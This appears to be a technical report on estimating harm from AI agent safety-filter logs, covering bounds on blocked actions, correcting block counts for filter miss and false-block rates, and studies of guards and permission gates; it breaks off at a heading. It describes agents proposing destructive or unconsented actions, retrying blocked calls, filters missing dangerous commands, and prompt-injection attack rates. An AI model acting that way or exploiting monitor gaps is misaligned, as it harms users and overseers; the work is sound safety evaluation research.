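The 2018 paper avoids the long product by weighting each state according to how often each policy visits it. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that policies can be evaluated over long episodes if the environment follows the same rules at every step and its next state depends only on the present one. Otherwise, evaluation is feasible only for policies close to the logged one. But weighting states requires the filtered system to visit every state that the unfiltered agent would reach. If the filter always blocks the deletion of shared branches, the log contains no state in which the agent has deleted them.

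### What recorded proposals add

Removing the filter without telling the agent would change nothing for it before the first block. Its logged proposals up to and including that block are therefore a fair sample of what it would have tried without the filter, but they do not show what would have happened after the blocked action if it had gone ahead.

If the blocked command had run, the rest of the session might not have gone as recorded. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested a similar change by stopping coding agents partway through software tasks, rebuilding their environment and letting a different model take over. When the switch came 30% of the way through, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps still matched what happened. Gonuguntla also used complete recorded runs of the second model to predict the results of switching. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where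 either the predicted or the actual result was a success.

Swapping the model is a bigger change than allowing one blocked command, and the runs often diverged even when the same model continued. After an early restart, the smaller model matched its own earlier run for only 27% of the remaining steps, and the larger one for 74%. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how fast a session would diverge after one such command is allowed. But a successful deletion changes both the files and what the agent reads next, so the recorded continuation is weak evidence of what would have followed.

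### Changing the target

When the data cannot answer a question, evaluators can pick a nearby one that they can answer. Sachdeva and colleagues consider removing the unsupported actions from the target policy and sharing their probability among the rest:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{1 - \sum_{a' \in \mathcal{U}(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \notin \mathcal{U}(s).$$

If the blocked share is the same in every situation, the estimate for the example is 100 in 99,000, or about 0.101%. This figure is correct for an agent that never proposes anything the filter would block, but the company's agent does propose such actions.

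A more useful change is possible where the same kind of action sometimes runs and sometimes doesn't, as with approval prompts. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, build on a method that multiplies the odds of a treatment by a chosen factor $\delta$. Applied to the propensity $p$, it gives

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{\delta p}{\delta p + 1 - p}.$$

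If users now approve 20% of a certain kind of deletion, multiplying the odds of approval by 4 raises that to 50%. The evaluator can then estimate how much harm more lenient users would allow. But if the approval propensity $p$ is 0, it stays 0 however large the factor.

*Flip interventions* do something similar over many steps. In *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (2025), they leave alone any subject who would receive the treatment anyway, and switch the others to it with a probability that can be zero where the data are too thin. For a filter, this means releasing some blocked actions where similar ones have run before, and keeping the block everywhere else. *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers policies that depart only slightly from the logged one, which ensures good overlap.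 Gottesman and colleagues advise medical researchers to evaluate only policies similar to what physicians already do because, they write, "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried".

Evaluators can also shorten the period they evaluate. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used real logs to assess which tool and style a health-coaching agent should choose at each turn, and did not claim an unbiased estimate of the value of whole conversations. Looking only one step ahead avoids the long products of weights, but the logs still contain no outcome for an action that never ran.

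These substitutes suit a company that wants to relax a somewhat inconsistent filter a little. They do not help a company that is considering removing the filter, and if the filter always blocks the same actions, they cannot show what even a small relaxation of those blocks would do. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) concludes that existing data alone generally cannot remove the bias when much of the target policy is unsupported. The paper's method collects new data by trying the missing actions, which for a safety filter would mean letting some flagged actions run.

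## How much do the logs show without new data?

An evaluator who doesn't know what the blocked actions would have done can still work out every answer consistent with the log. Statisticians call this partial identification. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as partially identified if the observed data fit more than one value of it. The evaluator gets a lower and an upper bound, and each added assumption may bring them closer together.

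### Worst-case bounds

Let $b$ be the share of proposals that the filter blocks, and suppose that harm $Y$ always lies between $\ell$ and $u$. By the law of total probability,

$$E[Y] = (1-b)\,E[Y \mid \text{ran}] + b\,E[Y \mid \text{blocked}].$$

The log supplies everything on the right except the last average, which must itself lie between $\ell$ and $u$. Putting in each extreme gives

$$(1-b)\,E[Y \mid \text{ran}] + b\ell \;\le\; E[Y] \;\le\; (1-b)\,E[Y \mid \text{ran}] + bu.$$

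The distance between the bounds is $b(u-\ell)$, the blocked share times the range of the outcome. In the running example, the filter blocks 1% of proposals and an action either does harm or doesn't, so the bounds are one percentage point apart. They are 0.1% and 1.1%, which match the results of the two earlier ways of scoring the log.

With 100,000 proposals, sampling error widens the interval only slightly, to roughly 0.08% to 1.16%. Nearly all of that width comes from not knowing what would have happened if the blocked actions had run.

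Economists often call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who proposed this kind of analysis in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) says this approach has "maximal credibility" because it assumes nothing about why the outcomes are missing. In 1953, the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers but gave them up as too cautious to be useful, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference*.

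The bounds can be useful when the filter blocks few actions. A company that could tolerate harm from 2% of actions would know from the log alone that the first agent stays below that limit. The bounds also prevent a mistake from the last section, where reweighting made a second agent look half as harmful as the first. The filter blocked 10% of the second agent's proposals, so the bounds on its harm rate run from 0.05% to 10.05%. This range contains the first agent's whole interval, so the evaluator can't tell from the log which agent is more harmful.

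The log alone can never show that the filter prevents any harm, because the lower bound always allows for the possibility that every blocked action was harmless.

Bounds can also replace the unstable estimate from a filter that lets through one flagged action in 1,000. In *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) choose a cutoff and treat every case with a propensity below it as missing. Here that means discarding the one released action and going back to an interval of about 0.1% to 1.1%. In simulations with weak overlap, the paper's intervals were shorter than those from conventional methods and contained the true value more often.

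The bounds are much wider for whole sessions, because almost anything could have happened after the first blocked action if the filter had let it through. If blocks occurred independently across the example's 1,000 sessions, about 63% of sessions would contain at least one, and the bounds on the share of sessions that end in harm could be about 63 percentage points apart. If blocks came in clusters of ten, the gap would be at most 10 points.

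### Harm without a ceiling

If the evaluator measures harm in money rather than as yes or no, the upper bound depends on the largest loss that one action could cause. If that loss is $10 million and 1% of proposals are blocked, the upper bound on the average loss is $100,000 per proposal, or $10 billion over the 100,000 proposals in the log. This bound is correct but useless for making decisions. If the loss from one action has no limit, the average has no upper bound.

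The logs still give bounds on some quantities when outcomes can be arbitrarily large. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* applies the same argument to the share of outcomes below any chosen value, where the gap between the upper and lower bounds equals the share of missing outcomes. At least 98,900 of the 100,000 proposals are harmless, so the 95th percentile of loss is zero however much damage the blocked commands would have done. Unfortunately, an evaluator of a safety filter mostly wants to know about the remaining 1.1%.

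### Higher score, at least as much harm

Suppose the filter gives each action a risk score and blocks everything above a threshold. If average harm never falls as the score rises, a mild assumption called monotonicity, then the blocked actions are on average at least as harmful as the actions that ran with scores just below the threshold.

Suppose 20% of those are harmful. Few executed actions score that high, so the harmful share of all executed actions can still be 0.1%. Under this assumption, at least 20% of the blocked actions are harmful too, which adds at least 0.2 percentage points and puts the total between 0.3% and 1.1%.

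Monotonicity raises the lower bound and leaves the upper bound unchanged. The upper bound is more useful for deciding whether it is safe to remove the filter, but the evaluator can now say that the filter prevents some harm and can rank the two agents. If 20% of the second agent's actions just below the threshold are harmful too, its total is at least 2.05%, above the first agent's maximum of 1.1%.

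All of this depends on having a score. With just yes-or-no verdicts, the evaluator could assume only that blocked actions are, on average, at least as harmful as executed ones, which would raise the lower bound from 0.1% to 0.101%.

The assumption can also be wrong. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar one on data from a computer science workshop and a large AI conference. The assumption there was that a reviewer who matches a paper better on every measure, such as interest in it and similarity to their own work, will report at least as much expertise. It held for 76% to 80% of the pairs of reviews that could be compared this way. Individual ratings are noisy, so it might still hold for averages. A more basic worry with filters is that a score often reflects the classifier's confidence that an action breaks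 a rule, rather than how serious the breach would be, so a trivial breach can score higher than a disastrous one.

### A limit on the slope

To bring the upper bound down, the evaluator has to assume that harm does not rise too fast. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use a standard form of this assumption, called Lipschitz smoothness. Let $x$ describe an action and its situation, let $\mu(x)$ be the average harm if the action runs, and let $d$ measure the distance between two descriptions. The assumption is that

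$$|\mu(x) - \mu(x')| \le L\,d(x,x'),$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope allowed.

The method first separates the actions that had some chance of running from those that had none. For the first group it uses ordinary reweighting. It also fits a model $\hat\mu$ of harm to the actions that ran, but uses the model only for those actions and never to predict the blocked ones directly. Each executed action $j$ then limits how harmful a blocked action $i$ can be. If $j$ does harm 20% of the time and the slope limit allows a change of 10 percentage points over the distance between them, then $i$ does harm between 10% and 30% of the time. Taking the tightest limits from all executed actions, and remembering that a rate lies between 0 and 1, gives

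$$\text{lower}_i = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{j\ \text{ran}}\big[\hat\mu(x_j) - L\,d(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big),$$

$$\text{upper}_i = \min\Big(1,\ \min_{j\ \text{ran}}\big[\hat\mu(x_j) + L\,d(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big).$$

The evaluator averages these over the blocked actions, multiplies by the blocked share and adds the known harm from the rest.

Khan and colleagues prove that the slope limits between blocked actions never affect the answer, so the evaluator can bound each blocked action on its own, using only the executed actions. Going from an executed action to a blocked one through another blocked one is never shorter than going directly, so it can't give a tighter limit. If the evaluator also assumes monotonicity, this shortcut fails, and it may be necessary to solve for all the blocked actions at once with a large linear program.

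In the running example, suppose the harm rate changes by at most one percentage point per score point and every blocked action lies ten points above the threshold. The harm rate at the threshold is 20%, so between 10% and 30% of the blocked actions are harmful. These actions add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points to the total harm rate, which is therefore between 0.2% and 0.4%.

| Assumption | Harmful share of blocked actions | Total harm rate |
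|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0.1% to 1.1% |
| Monotonicity | 20% to 100% | 0.3% to 1.1% |
| Slope limit | 10% to 30% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Both | 20% to 30% | 0.3% to 0.4% |

The table treats the 20% as exact. If it came from 50 executed actions near the threshold, ten of them harmful, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33%, and the slope-limit interval would widen to about 0.11–0.53%. Worst-case bounds avoid this problem because they don't depend on the harm rate at any one point. Khan and colleagues show that the extra error shrinks slowly when a description has many features. Halving it takes about eight times as much data with one feature and about a thousand times as much with eight.

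### Two tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues tried the method on two datasets where they could check the result. The first contains 1,299 yeast proteins, each with eight measurements and one of four class labels. They turned it into a decision problem in which each action is a guess at the label and a correct guess scores 1. The logging policy was a copy of the target policy, except that it never made guesses the target policy gave a probability below 5%.

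With 10,000 samples and $L = 5$, the interval came within 0.01 of containing the true value in 98.4% of runs, compared with 99.2% for worst-case bounds. With 1,000 samples, the figures fell to 70.6% and 75.0%, because neither interval accounts for sampling error. $L = 5$ is also a weak assumption, because if two proteins differ by 0.2 on a single measurement scaled from 0 to 1, the outcome for one doesn't narrow the range of possible outcomes for the other.

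With $L = 1$, the fitted model was steeper than the limit allowed in every run with 3,000 samples or more, so the method gave no interval. With $L = 2$, no violations appeared in samples of 1,000 to 4,000, but the model exceeded the limit in about 89% of runs with 10,000 samples. An evaluator with a small log could have used $L = 2$ without noticing that it was wrong.

The second test is closer to a safety filter. In 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to visitors on its front page, so its records can be used to estimate how any rule for choosing articles would have performed. Khan and colleagues deleted records to imitate a cautious rule that showed only the more promising half of the articles to visitors who seemed unlikely to click. They then used the remaining records to evaluate less cautious rules. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the cases had no overlap.

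With $L = 1$, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case ones, with the smallest reduction where the most data was missing. A regression model's predictions alone overestimated the click rate. The equivalent mistake for a safety filter would be to underestimate the harm from the blocked actions. The intervals were wider where the model's predictions were less accurate. At larger values of $L$, the intervals consistently overlapped with the estimate from the full random data.

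### Choosing the slope

In the running example, the log fixes the centre of the slope-limit interval, but the width comes entirely from the assumed slope $L$, the distance and the blocked share. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an earlier method's bounds on a treatment effect use no data at all when a slope limit is the only assumption. The results therefore depend heavily on where $L$ comes from.

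Khan and colleagues suggest deciding what a policy has to achieve and then finding the steepest slope at which it would still do so, rather than settling on one slope beforehand. Suppose the company in the example could accept a total harm rate of 0.5%. The blocked actions could then be harmful up to 40% of the time, which is 20 percentage points more than at the threshold. These actions score ten points above the threshold, so the company stays within its limit as long as harm rises by no more than two percentage points per score point. Its engineers can debate whether that is plausible, which is easier than debating the harm rate directly.

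The executed actions can show that a proposed limit on how fast harm rises with the score is too low, since harm may already rise faster below the threshold, but not that the limit is high enough. If harm rose by half a point per score point up to the threshold and by five points beyond it, the log would look the same as if it rose by half a point throughout. Such a change in rate is more likely when the threshold is well placed.

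Researchers deal with this by adding a margin. Saveski and colleagues compared pairs of observed reviews and used slope limits that fewer than 10%, 5% or 1% of the pairs exceeded. They acknowledge that this assumes the unseen pairs are equally smooth. The method suited their setting because the typical unseen pair was only about 0.001 away from an observed one, on a scale from 0 to 1. At that distance, even a very high slope limit greatly narrows the range of possible outcomes.

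### A pretrial rule with no overlap

Courts have used fixed rules that create the same gap. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2025) analysed a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of an algorithm that advises judges on whether to release people before trial. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and the judge saw the algorithm's assessment in 948 of them. The assessment included a flag warning of a new violent offence if the defendant had at least 4 points. The trial varied whether the judge saw the assessment, but the rule for the flag stayed fixed, so there were no data on how judges would have treated a defendant with 5 points whose assessment carried no flag.

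The researchers wanted to know whether a different rule would be better. For each candidate rule $\pi$, they worked out its value $V$ under the least favourable outcomes that the data and a slope limit allowed, and then picked the rule whose worst case was best:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} V(\pi,\mu).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of outcome curves that fit the data and stay within the slope limit. The existing rule is one of the candidates, and its value can be estimated without extrapolation. If the slope limit is right, the chosen rule therefore can't do worse than the existing one, apart from statistical error. If there is too little data to support a change, the method keeps the existing rule.

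In the version of the study first posted in 2021, the researchers set the slope limits at three times the largest change they saw between neighbouring scores, which gave 0.047 and 1.3 per point. The second limit has no effect, because a probability can't change by more than 1. When a violent offence counted as 1 to 11 times as bad as a flag, the method raised the threshold for the flag from 4 points to 6, which would remove 95% of the flags. Outside that range, it left the threshold unchanged. It also found no safe change to the table that converts risk scores into bail recommendations.

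A company could use the same procedure to decide how far to relax its filter, but it would be less useful for deciding whether to remove the filter, which requires extrapolating all the way to the highest scores. In a test on the yeast data, Khan and colleagues found that the procedure's intervals were 43% to 58% wider than their own. They were wider because the procedure adds an allowance for statistical error, which helps in choosing a rule but is larger than an evaluator needs to measure one.

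*Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2022) compares groups with different thresholds and does not extrapolate beyond the lowest and highest of them. The method also assumes that people don't change their behaviour because a threshold has moved. An agent that knows its filter has been removed may well change its behaviour, and then none of the bounds here would apply.

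### Actions unlike anything that ran

The slope limit is most believable for blocked actions that closely resemble ones the filter allowed, as many false alarms probably do. It is less believable for the mass kill across two thousand pods, because the nearest executed action in the log might be an agent stopping one or two processes.

The method still works if the distance measure reflects the difference. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 blocked actions are so far from anything that ran that their harm could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, while the other 900 keep their limits of 10% and 30%. The total then lies between 0.19% and 0.47%, which is still much narrower than the worst-case range. However, those 100 actions could account for nearly all of the financial damage, which the interval doesn't measure.

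A distance measure that makes a dangerous action look close to a safe one is a worse problem. The commands to delete a test database and the live one may differ by a single word. Deleting the last copy of a file may do far more harm than deleting the second-last, although both commands remove one file. Khan and colleagues warn that average outcomes can differ sharply between categories, and that when descriptions have very many features, most points are far apart, which makes the bounds loose. An evaluator would do better to measure distance using a few features that bear on damage, such as whether a backup exists and who owns the data, than using the text of the command.

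If the slope limit is wrong, the true harm rate can fall outside the calculated range, as it does for the second agent. With the same 20% at the threshold, the same limit and the same distance of ten points, the calculated range for its total harm rate would be 1.05% to 3.05%. Its true rate is 5.05%, and no one could detect the error from the log of executed actions.

Fitting several different models gives some warning of unreliable estimates. In the workshop data, Saveski and colleagues found that their models' estimates were similar for assignments close to the real one but differed significantly for those far from it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because all the models are fitted to the same executed actions and could miss the same sharp change in outcomes. For blocked actions unlike any that ran, a cautious evaluator would keep the worst-case bounds and review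 each proposal individually.

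## What do blocked attempts reveal about the agent?

A blocked action has no outcome, but the agent did try to take it. Evaluators can count such attempts without assuming anything about what would have happened next. The number of blocks can differ from the number of dangerous attempts because filters stop some harmless actions and miss some dangerous ones. An evaluator who knows how often the filter makes each mistake can correct the count for both.

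### Correcting for the filter's errors

Let $\alpha$ be the attempt rate, here the share of checked actions that are dangerous, and let the filter have a miss rate $m$ and a false-block rate $f$. It blocks a share $1-m$ of the dangerous actions and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, so the overall block rate is

$$b = \alpha(1-m) + (1-\alpha)f.$$

Solving for the attempt rate gives

$$\alpha = \frac{b-f}{1-m-f}.$$

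Epidemiologists use the same correction to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Anthropic published both error rates for auto mode in March 2026. The miss rate was the 17% mentioned earlier, measured on 52 real overeager actions, and the false-block rate was 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions. Suppose auto mode blocks 0.6% of the calls it checks at another company. The attempt rate is then (0.006 − 0.004) / (1 − 0.17 − 0.004), or about 0.24%.

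| | Blocked | Ran | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 2,010 | 410 | 2,420 |
| Harmless | 3,990 | 993,590 | 997,580 |
| Total | 6,000 | 994,000 | 1,000,000 |

The agents made about 2,400 dangerous attempts, and about 400 of those ran. Auto mode rarely blocks a harmless call, but harmless calls outnumber dangerous ones by about 400 to one, so two-thirds of the blocks were false alarms. An evaluator who counted every block as a dangerous attempt would estimate an attempt rate two and a half times the true rate.

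If auto mode had blocked only 0.3% of the calls, the formula would give a negative attempt rate. That can happen by chance in a small log, but in a log of a million calls it would mean the published false-block rate is too high for this company's traffic.

### A small error in the false-block rate

Uncertainty in the false-block rate affects this estimate more than uncertainty in the miss rate, even though the miss rate comes from a sample of only 52. A false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 calls means about 40 blocks, so from sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from 0.29% to 0.54%. As the rate rises across that range, the estimated number of dangerous attempts falls from about 3,700 to about 700. A miss rate of 17% means about nine misses in 52, so the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 30%, but across that range the estimate rises only from 2,200 to 2,900.

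The difference arises because the correction subtracts the false-block rate from a block rate that is only slightly larger. Each change of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-block rate shifts the estimate by about 1,200 attempts. The miss rate has more influence on the number of dangerous actions that ran, which rises from about 170 to 860 over the same range.

Anthropic also does not explain how it established that the 10,000 calls were harmless. If dangerous attempts occurred among them at the rate just estimated, 24 of the calls would be dangerous attempts, and about 20 of the 40 blocks would have been correct. The false-block rate would then be about 0.2%, and the estimate would double to 4,800 attempts.

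Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by reviewing a random sample of the blocked actions. Suppose they read 300 of the 6,000 and judge 100 to be dangerous. The dangerous share of all blocks is then between about 28% and 39%. Applying that range to all 6,000 blocks and dividing by 0.83 to allow for misses gives between 2,000 and 2,800 dangerous attempts. This range is much narrower than before, and evaluators no longer need the false-block rate to calculate it. The reviewers still have to judge each action from its wording and context, because none of the blocked actions ran.

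### Who noticed the 52 dangerous actions?

Anthropic collected the 52 overeager actions from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the 17% miss rate is based only on dangerous actions that a person noticed. If auto mode misses the same things people miss, its true miss rate is higher.

The August 2026 study described earlier allows a rough check. In it, paid testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving a planted command did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had been changed. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to fill in a full table of their decisions.

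| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 4% of the dangerous commands that testers refused and 12% of those they approved. A test set built only from the refused commands would therefore have given a miss rate of 4%, when the rate for all the commands was 11%. The 4% is imprecise because it rests on six cases, but one would expect a lower miss rate on refused commands. The testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so a test set of refused commands would contain too few from long sessions.

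In the example, suppose that for every dangerous action somebody noticed, another went unnoticed, and that auto mode missed half of the unnoticed ones. The miss rate would then be 33.5%. The estimated number of attempts would rise to about 3,000, and about 1,000 dangerous actions would have run instead of 400.

A better miss rate requires labels for some of the actions that the filter allowed. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used a similar method to check a classifier that estimated what share of developers' written security rules a coding agent's built-in controls could enforce. The classifier's estimate was 16.6%, well above what human labels supported. Annotators labelled 60 items from each of the classifier's three output groups, and the analysis weighted each item by the size of its group. Because the sample included items from every group, it did not depend on what people had happened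 to notice.

Auto mode's misses are hard to find because they are so rare. In the example, reviewers would have to read about 2,400 allowed calls to find one. They could find misses with less reading by concentrating on calls that the fast first check flagged and the slower second check cleared. At the error rates Anthropic published for each check, about one in 320 of these calls would be dangerous, and these calls would include about 60% of all the misses. Reviewers would still need a smaller sample of the calls that neither check flagged.

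### What planted actions measure

Planting commands avoids the selection problem because researchers know about every dangerous action in advance. But the researchers also choose the attempt rate. Anthropic planted one command per session, so the rate doesn't depend on how careful the agent is. The 89% figure describes auto mode's response to those commands, and the study doesn't measure how often Claude proposes similar ones.

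Tests that provoke an agent into breaking rules have a similar limitation. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built test requests designed to produce either a permitted tool call or a forbidden one. They ran the resulting calls in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, regardless of the guard's verdict, so they could observe the outcomes of calls the guard would have blocked. A deployed filter's log never contains those outcomes. An agent that had not seen the rules broke them in over 98% of the episodes meant to produce a violation. That figure mostly reflects how the researchers wrote the requests and chose the cases, so it is weak evidence of how often the agent would break the rules in ordinary use.

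A filter's error rate on one kind of action may not apply to other kinds. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested AI guardrails on classifying actions by computer-use agents as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The best guardrail overall correctly classified all 49 actions from ordinary tasks, but only half of the 58 actions from tasks where the researchers had added a hazard to the environment, such as files that the agent should leave alone.

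In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old branches. The classifier judged 160 actions that would change something. It missed 64 of the 91 dangerous ones ($m$ = 70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 harmless ones ($f$ = 31.9%). Because it blocked harmless actions slightly more often than dangerous ones, the denominator of the correction, $1-m-f$, is slightly below zero, and no formula can recover an attempt rate from blocks like these.

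The test also shows that using error rates measured elsewhere can give a wrong estimate. The overall block rate was 30.6%, which implies an attempt rate of 37% under Anthropic's published error rates, but the true attempt rate was 57%. Ji and colleagues note that their results do not contradict Anthropic's, because they designed the requests to be close to the boundary of what the user had authorised. An evaluator should therefore measure error rates on traffic similar to the log being evaluated. The filter version should also be the same, because Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since March.

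### Blocks that are not violations

A filter can apply its rules correctly and still block an action that isn't misconduct. *TACT-Bench* (2026) counted the calls that two guards blocked in 1,242 benign episodes each. One of them, Policy-Guard, required the agent to complete checklist steps such as getting explicit confirmation. It blocked 374 calls across 307 episodes, and the task authorised 322 of them. Policy-Guard later allowed 175 of these authorised calls, once the agent had completed the missing step, but never allowed the other 147. The other guard blocked calls in 32 episodes, and none of those calls was authorised. Raw counts of blocked calls would therefore give very different impressions of the same agents, depending on which guard was used.

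*NOMOS* (2026) describes an agent that tried to book a flight after the customer confirmed it, but the booking failed because the data was in the wrong format. The agent tried again without asking. The filter blocked the retry because the rules required confirmation immediately before each booking, and the customer's confirmation covered only the first attempt. The rule was reasonable, since a retry may differ from what the customer approved. But someone reading only the block log would see an agent trying to book a flight without permission.

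The number of blocks also depends on the work, so a company could double its count by giving the same agent different tasks. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks without telling them about the security restrictions in place. Under the strictest settings, about a third of the trials with complete records included at least one blocked action. The share was 14% on tasks whose standard solution still worked and 68% on tasks that the restrictions made impossible. Five tasks accounted for half of all the blocks.

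Companies can easily read too much into a block rate. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of one team's session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". That may be right, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one false block in $n$ calls is $1-0.996^n$, so if Gusto's sessions averaged about 26 checked calls, about 10% would include a denial even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous.

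### LeanGuard: 33 calls and 1,702 calls

Running the same tasks with and without a filter should make the attempt rate easier to interpret. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen language models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Each model did every task once with no guard, once with a guard that only refused forbidden calls, and once with a guard that also explained which rule the call had broken. The researchers wrote the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that the guard applies them correctly.

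In the unguarded arm, at least 33 forbidden calls ran and changed something, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. In the two guarded arms, the guard stopped 1,702 calls before they ran. Because these two numbers count different things, they don't show that the guard prevented about 1,700 violations or that the models attempted 50 times as many forbidden actions when guarded.

The 1,702 calls come from twice as many episodes and include everything the guard stopped. Sankar and colleagues sorted the policy denials by what would have fixed them. The rest were malformed calls and technical faults.

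| What the stopped call needed | Calls |
|---|---|
| A tool that the agent actually had | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different details, such as another payment method | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the rules did not allow the action | 153 |
| A working connection between the guard and the task | 72 |
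| Correctly formed arguments | 17 |

Only 153 of the calls (9%) were for actions that the rules did not allow at all. Most of the 534 calls in the first row were attempts to use tools on the customer's own phone. Such calls do nothing with or without a guard. In the replay of the unguarded episodes, none of the 312 invalid calls changed anything. For 88 of the 252 calls with wrong details, a search program found a small change that made the call acceptable, usually sending the refund to the original payment method.

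The 33 calls, by contrast, are a minimum. They exclude calls that only read information, some of which the guard also stops, and calls that broke only the two rules stricter than the benchmark's own, which account for 164 of the stopped calls. More importantly, the researchers could not check afterwards whether a customer in an unguarded episode had agreed to an action. In the guarded arms, 338 of the stopped calls were changes that the customer had not confirmed.

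A fairer comparison would count calls that broke a rule, whether or not they ran. The unguarded arm had at most 588 of these, excluding violations of consent and the two stricter rules, while the guarded arms averaged 851 stopped calls each. This narrows the gap to less than a factor of two, and retries, technical faults and the excluded rules could explain much of it.

An AI judge that read the dialogues, including the parts about consent, flagged a violation in 9.7% of the unguarded episodes, compared with 2.0% for the replay. But it also flagged 5.6% of episodes when the guard gave bare refusals and 6.5% when it explained them, although the guard had approved every call that ran. Some of those flags concerned requirements that the formal rules left out, and others were mistakes by the judge. The models completed slightly fewer tasks with the guard, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with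 explanations, compared with 72.7% unguarded.

Sankar and colleagues also tested the guard against attacks that use hostile instructions. The guard cut the success rate of attacks in the user's own messages from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks hidden in material the agent read from 22.3% to 3.8%. But its permissions in this test covered only reading, so success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In six of the test's domains, the guard would have stopped at least one call in 73% of unguarded episodes with an attack and 76% of ordinary unguarded episodes, so an evaluator who used the presence of a block to detect attacks would have done slightly worse than chance.

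### Counting first attempts

An agent often tries again after a refusal, and each retry adds to the block count. In the LeanGuard experiment, the guard blocked 983 calls for 620 distinct actions when it gave no explanations, and 719 calls for 526 actions when it did. The models, tasks and rules were the same, so the wording of a refusal can change the number of blocks by about a quarter. The model's next attempt at the action repeated the same call after 30% of refusals without an explanation, compared with 22% of refusals with one.

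Davidovich and colleagues found that retries also depend on the type of restriction. Trials that ran into the network limits recorded an average of 10.5 network denials, while those that ran into the limits on administrator rights recorded an average of 1.4 administrator-rights denials. Network denials therefore made up about 90% of all blocks. The numbers of affected trials were closer, at 500 for the network and 283 for administrator rights.

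It is therefore better to count sessions in which the agent made at least one dangerous attempt, and to use only the first such attempt in each. This removes retries, which are partly a response to the filter, and the effect of any limit on denials per session.

The first block in a session may be a false alarm, however, and in long sessions it often will be. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a third of sessions with 100 checked calls would contain at least one false alarm. Evaluators need to review the blocks in each session in order until they reach a blocked action they judge dangerous. If an earlier false alarm has already changed the agent's behaviour, they should record that too.

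Suppose the million calls in the example came from 10,000 sessions of 100 calls each. If the 2,010 correct blocks all fell in different sessions, 20% of sessions would contain one. If the agent kept retrying, so that the blocks came in runs of three with each run in a different session, 6.7% would. The number of blocks is the same in both cases, but the first agent tries dangerous things in three times as many sessions.

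In some sessions, the filter will miss every dangerous attempt. If $s$ is the share of sessions with a correctly blocked attempt, the share with any dangerous attempt is at least $s$ and at most $s/(1-m)$, where $m$ is the miss rate for first attempts. With a miss rate of 17%, this share is between 20% and 24% for the agent whose attempts are spread out and between 6.7% and 8.1% for the agent that retries.

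*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that one guard denied 93 calls across 68 of 600 airline trials and 153 calls across 131 of 1,368 retail trials. About 11% of airline trials and 10% of retail trials therefore had at least one denied call, but the average number of denied calls per trial differed more, at 0.16 and 0.11. Most of the affected trials still succeeded (76% for airline and 82% for retail), and the most common problem was a missing check or confirmation.

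### When there are no attempts

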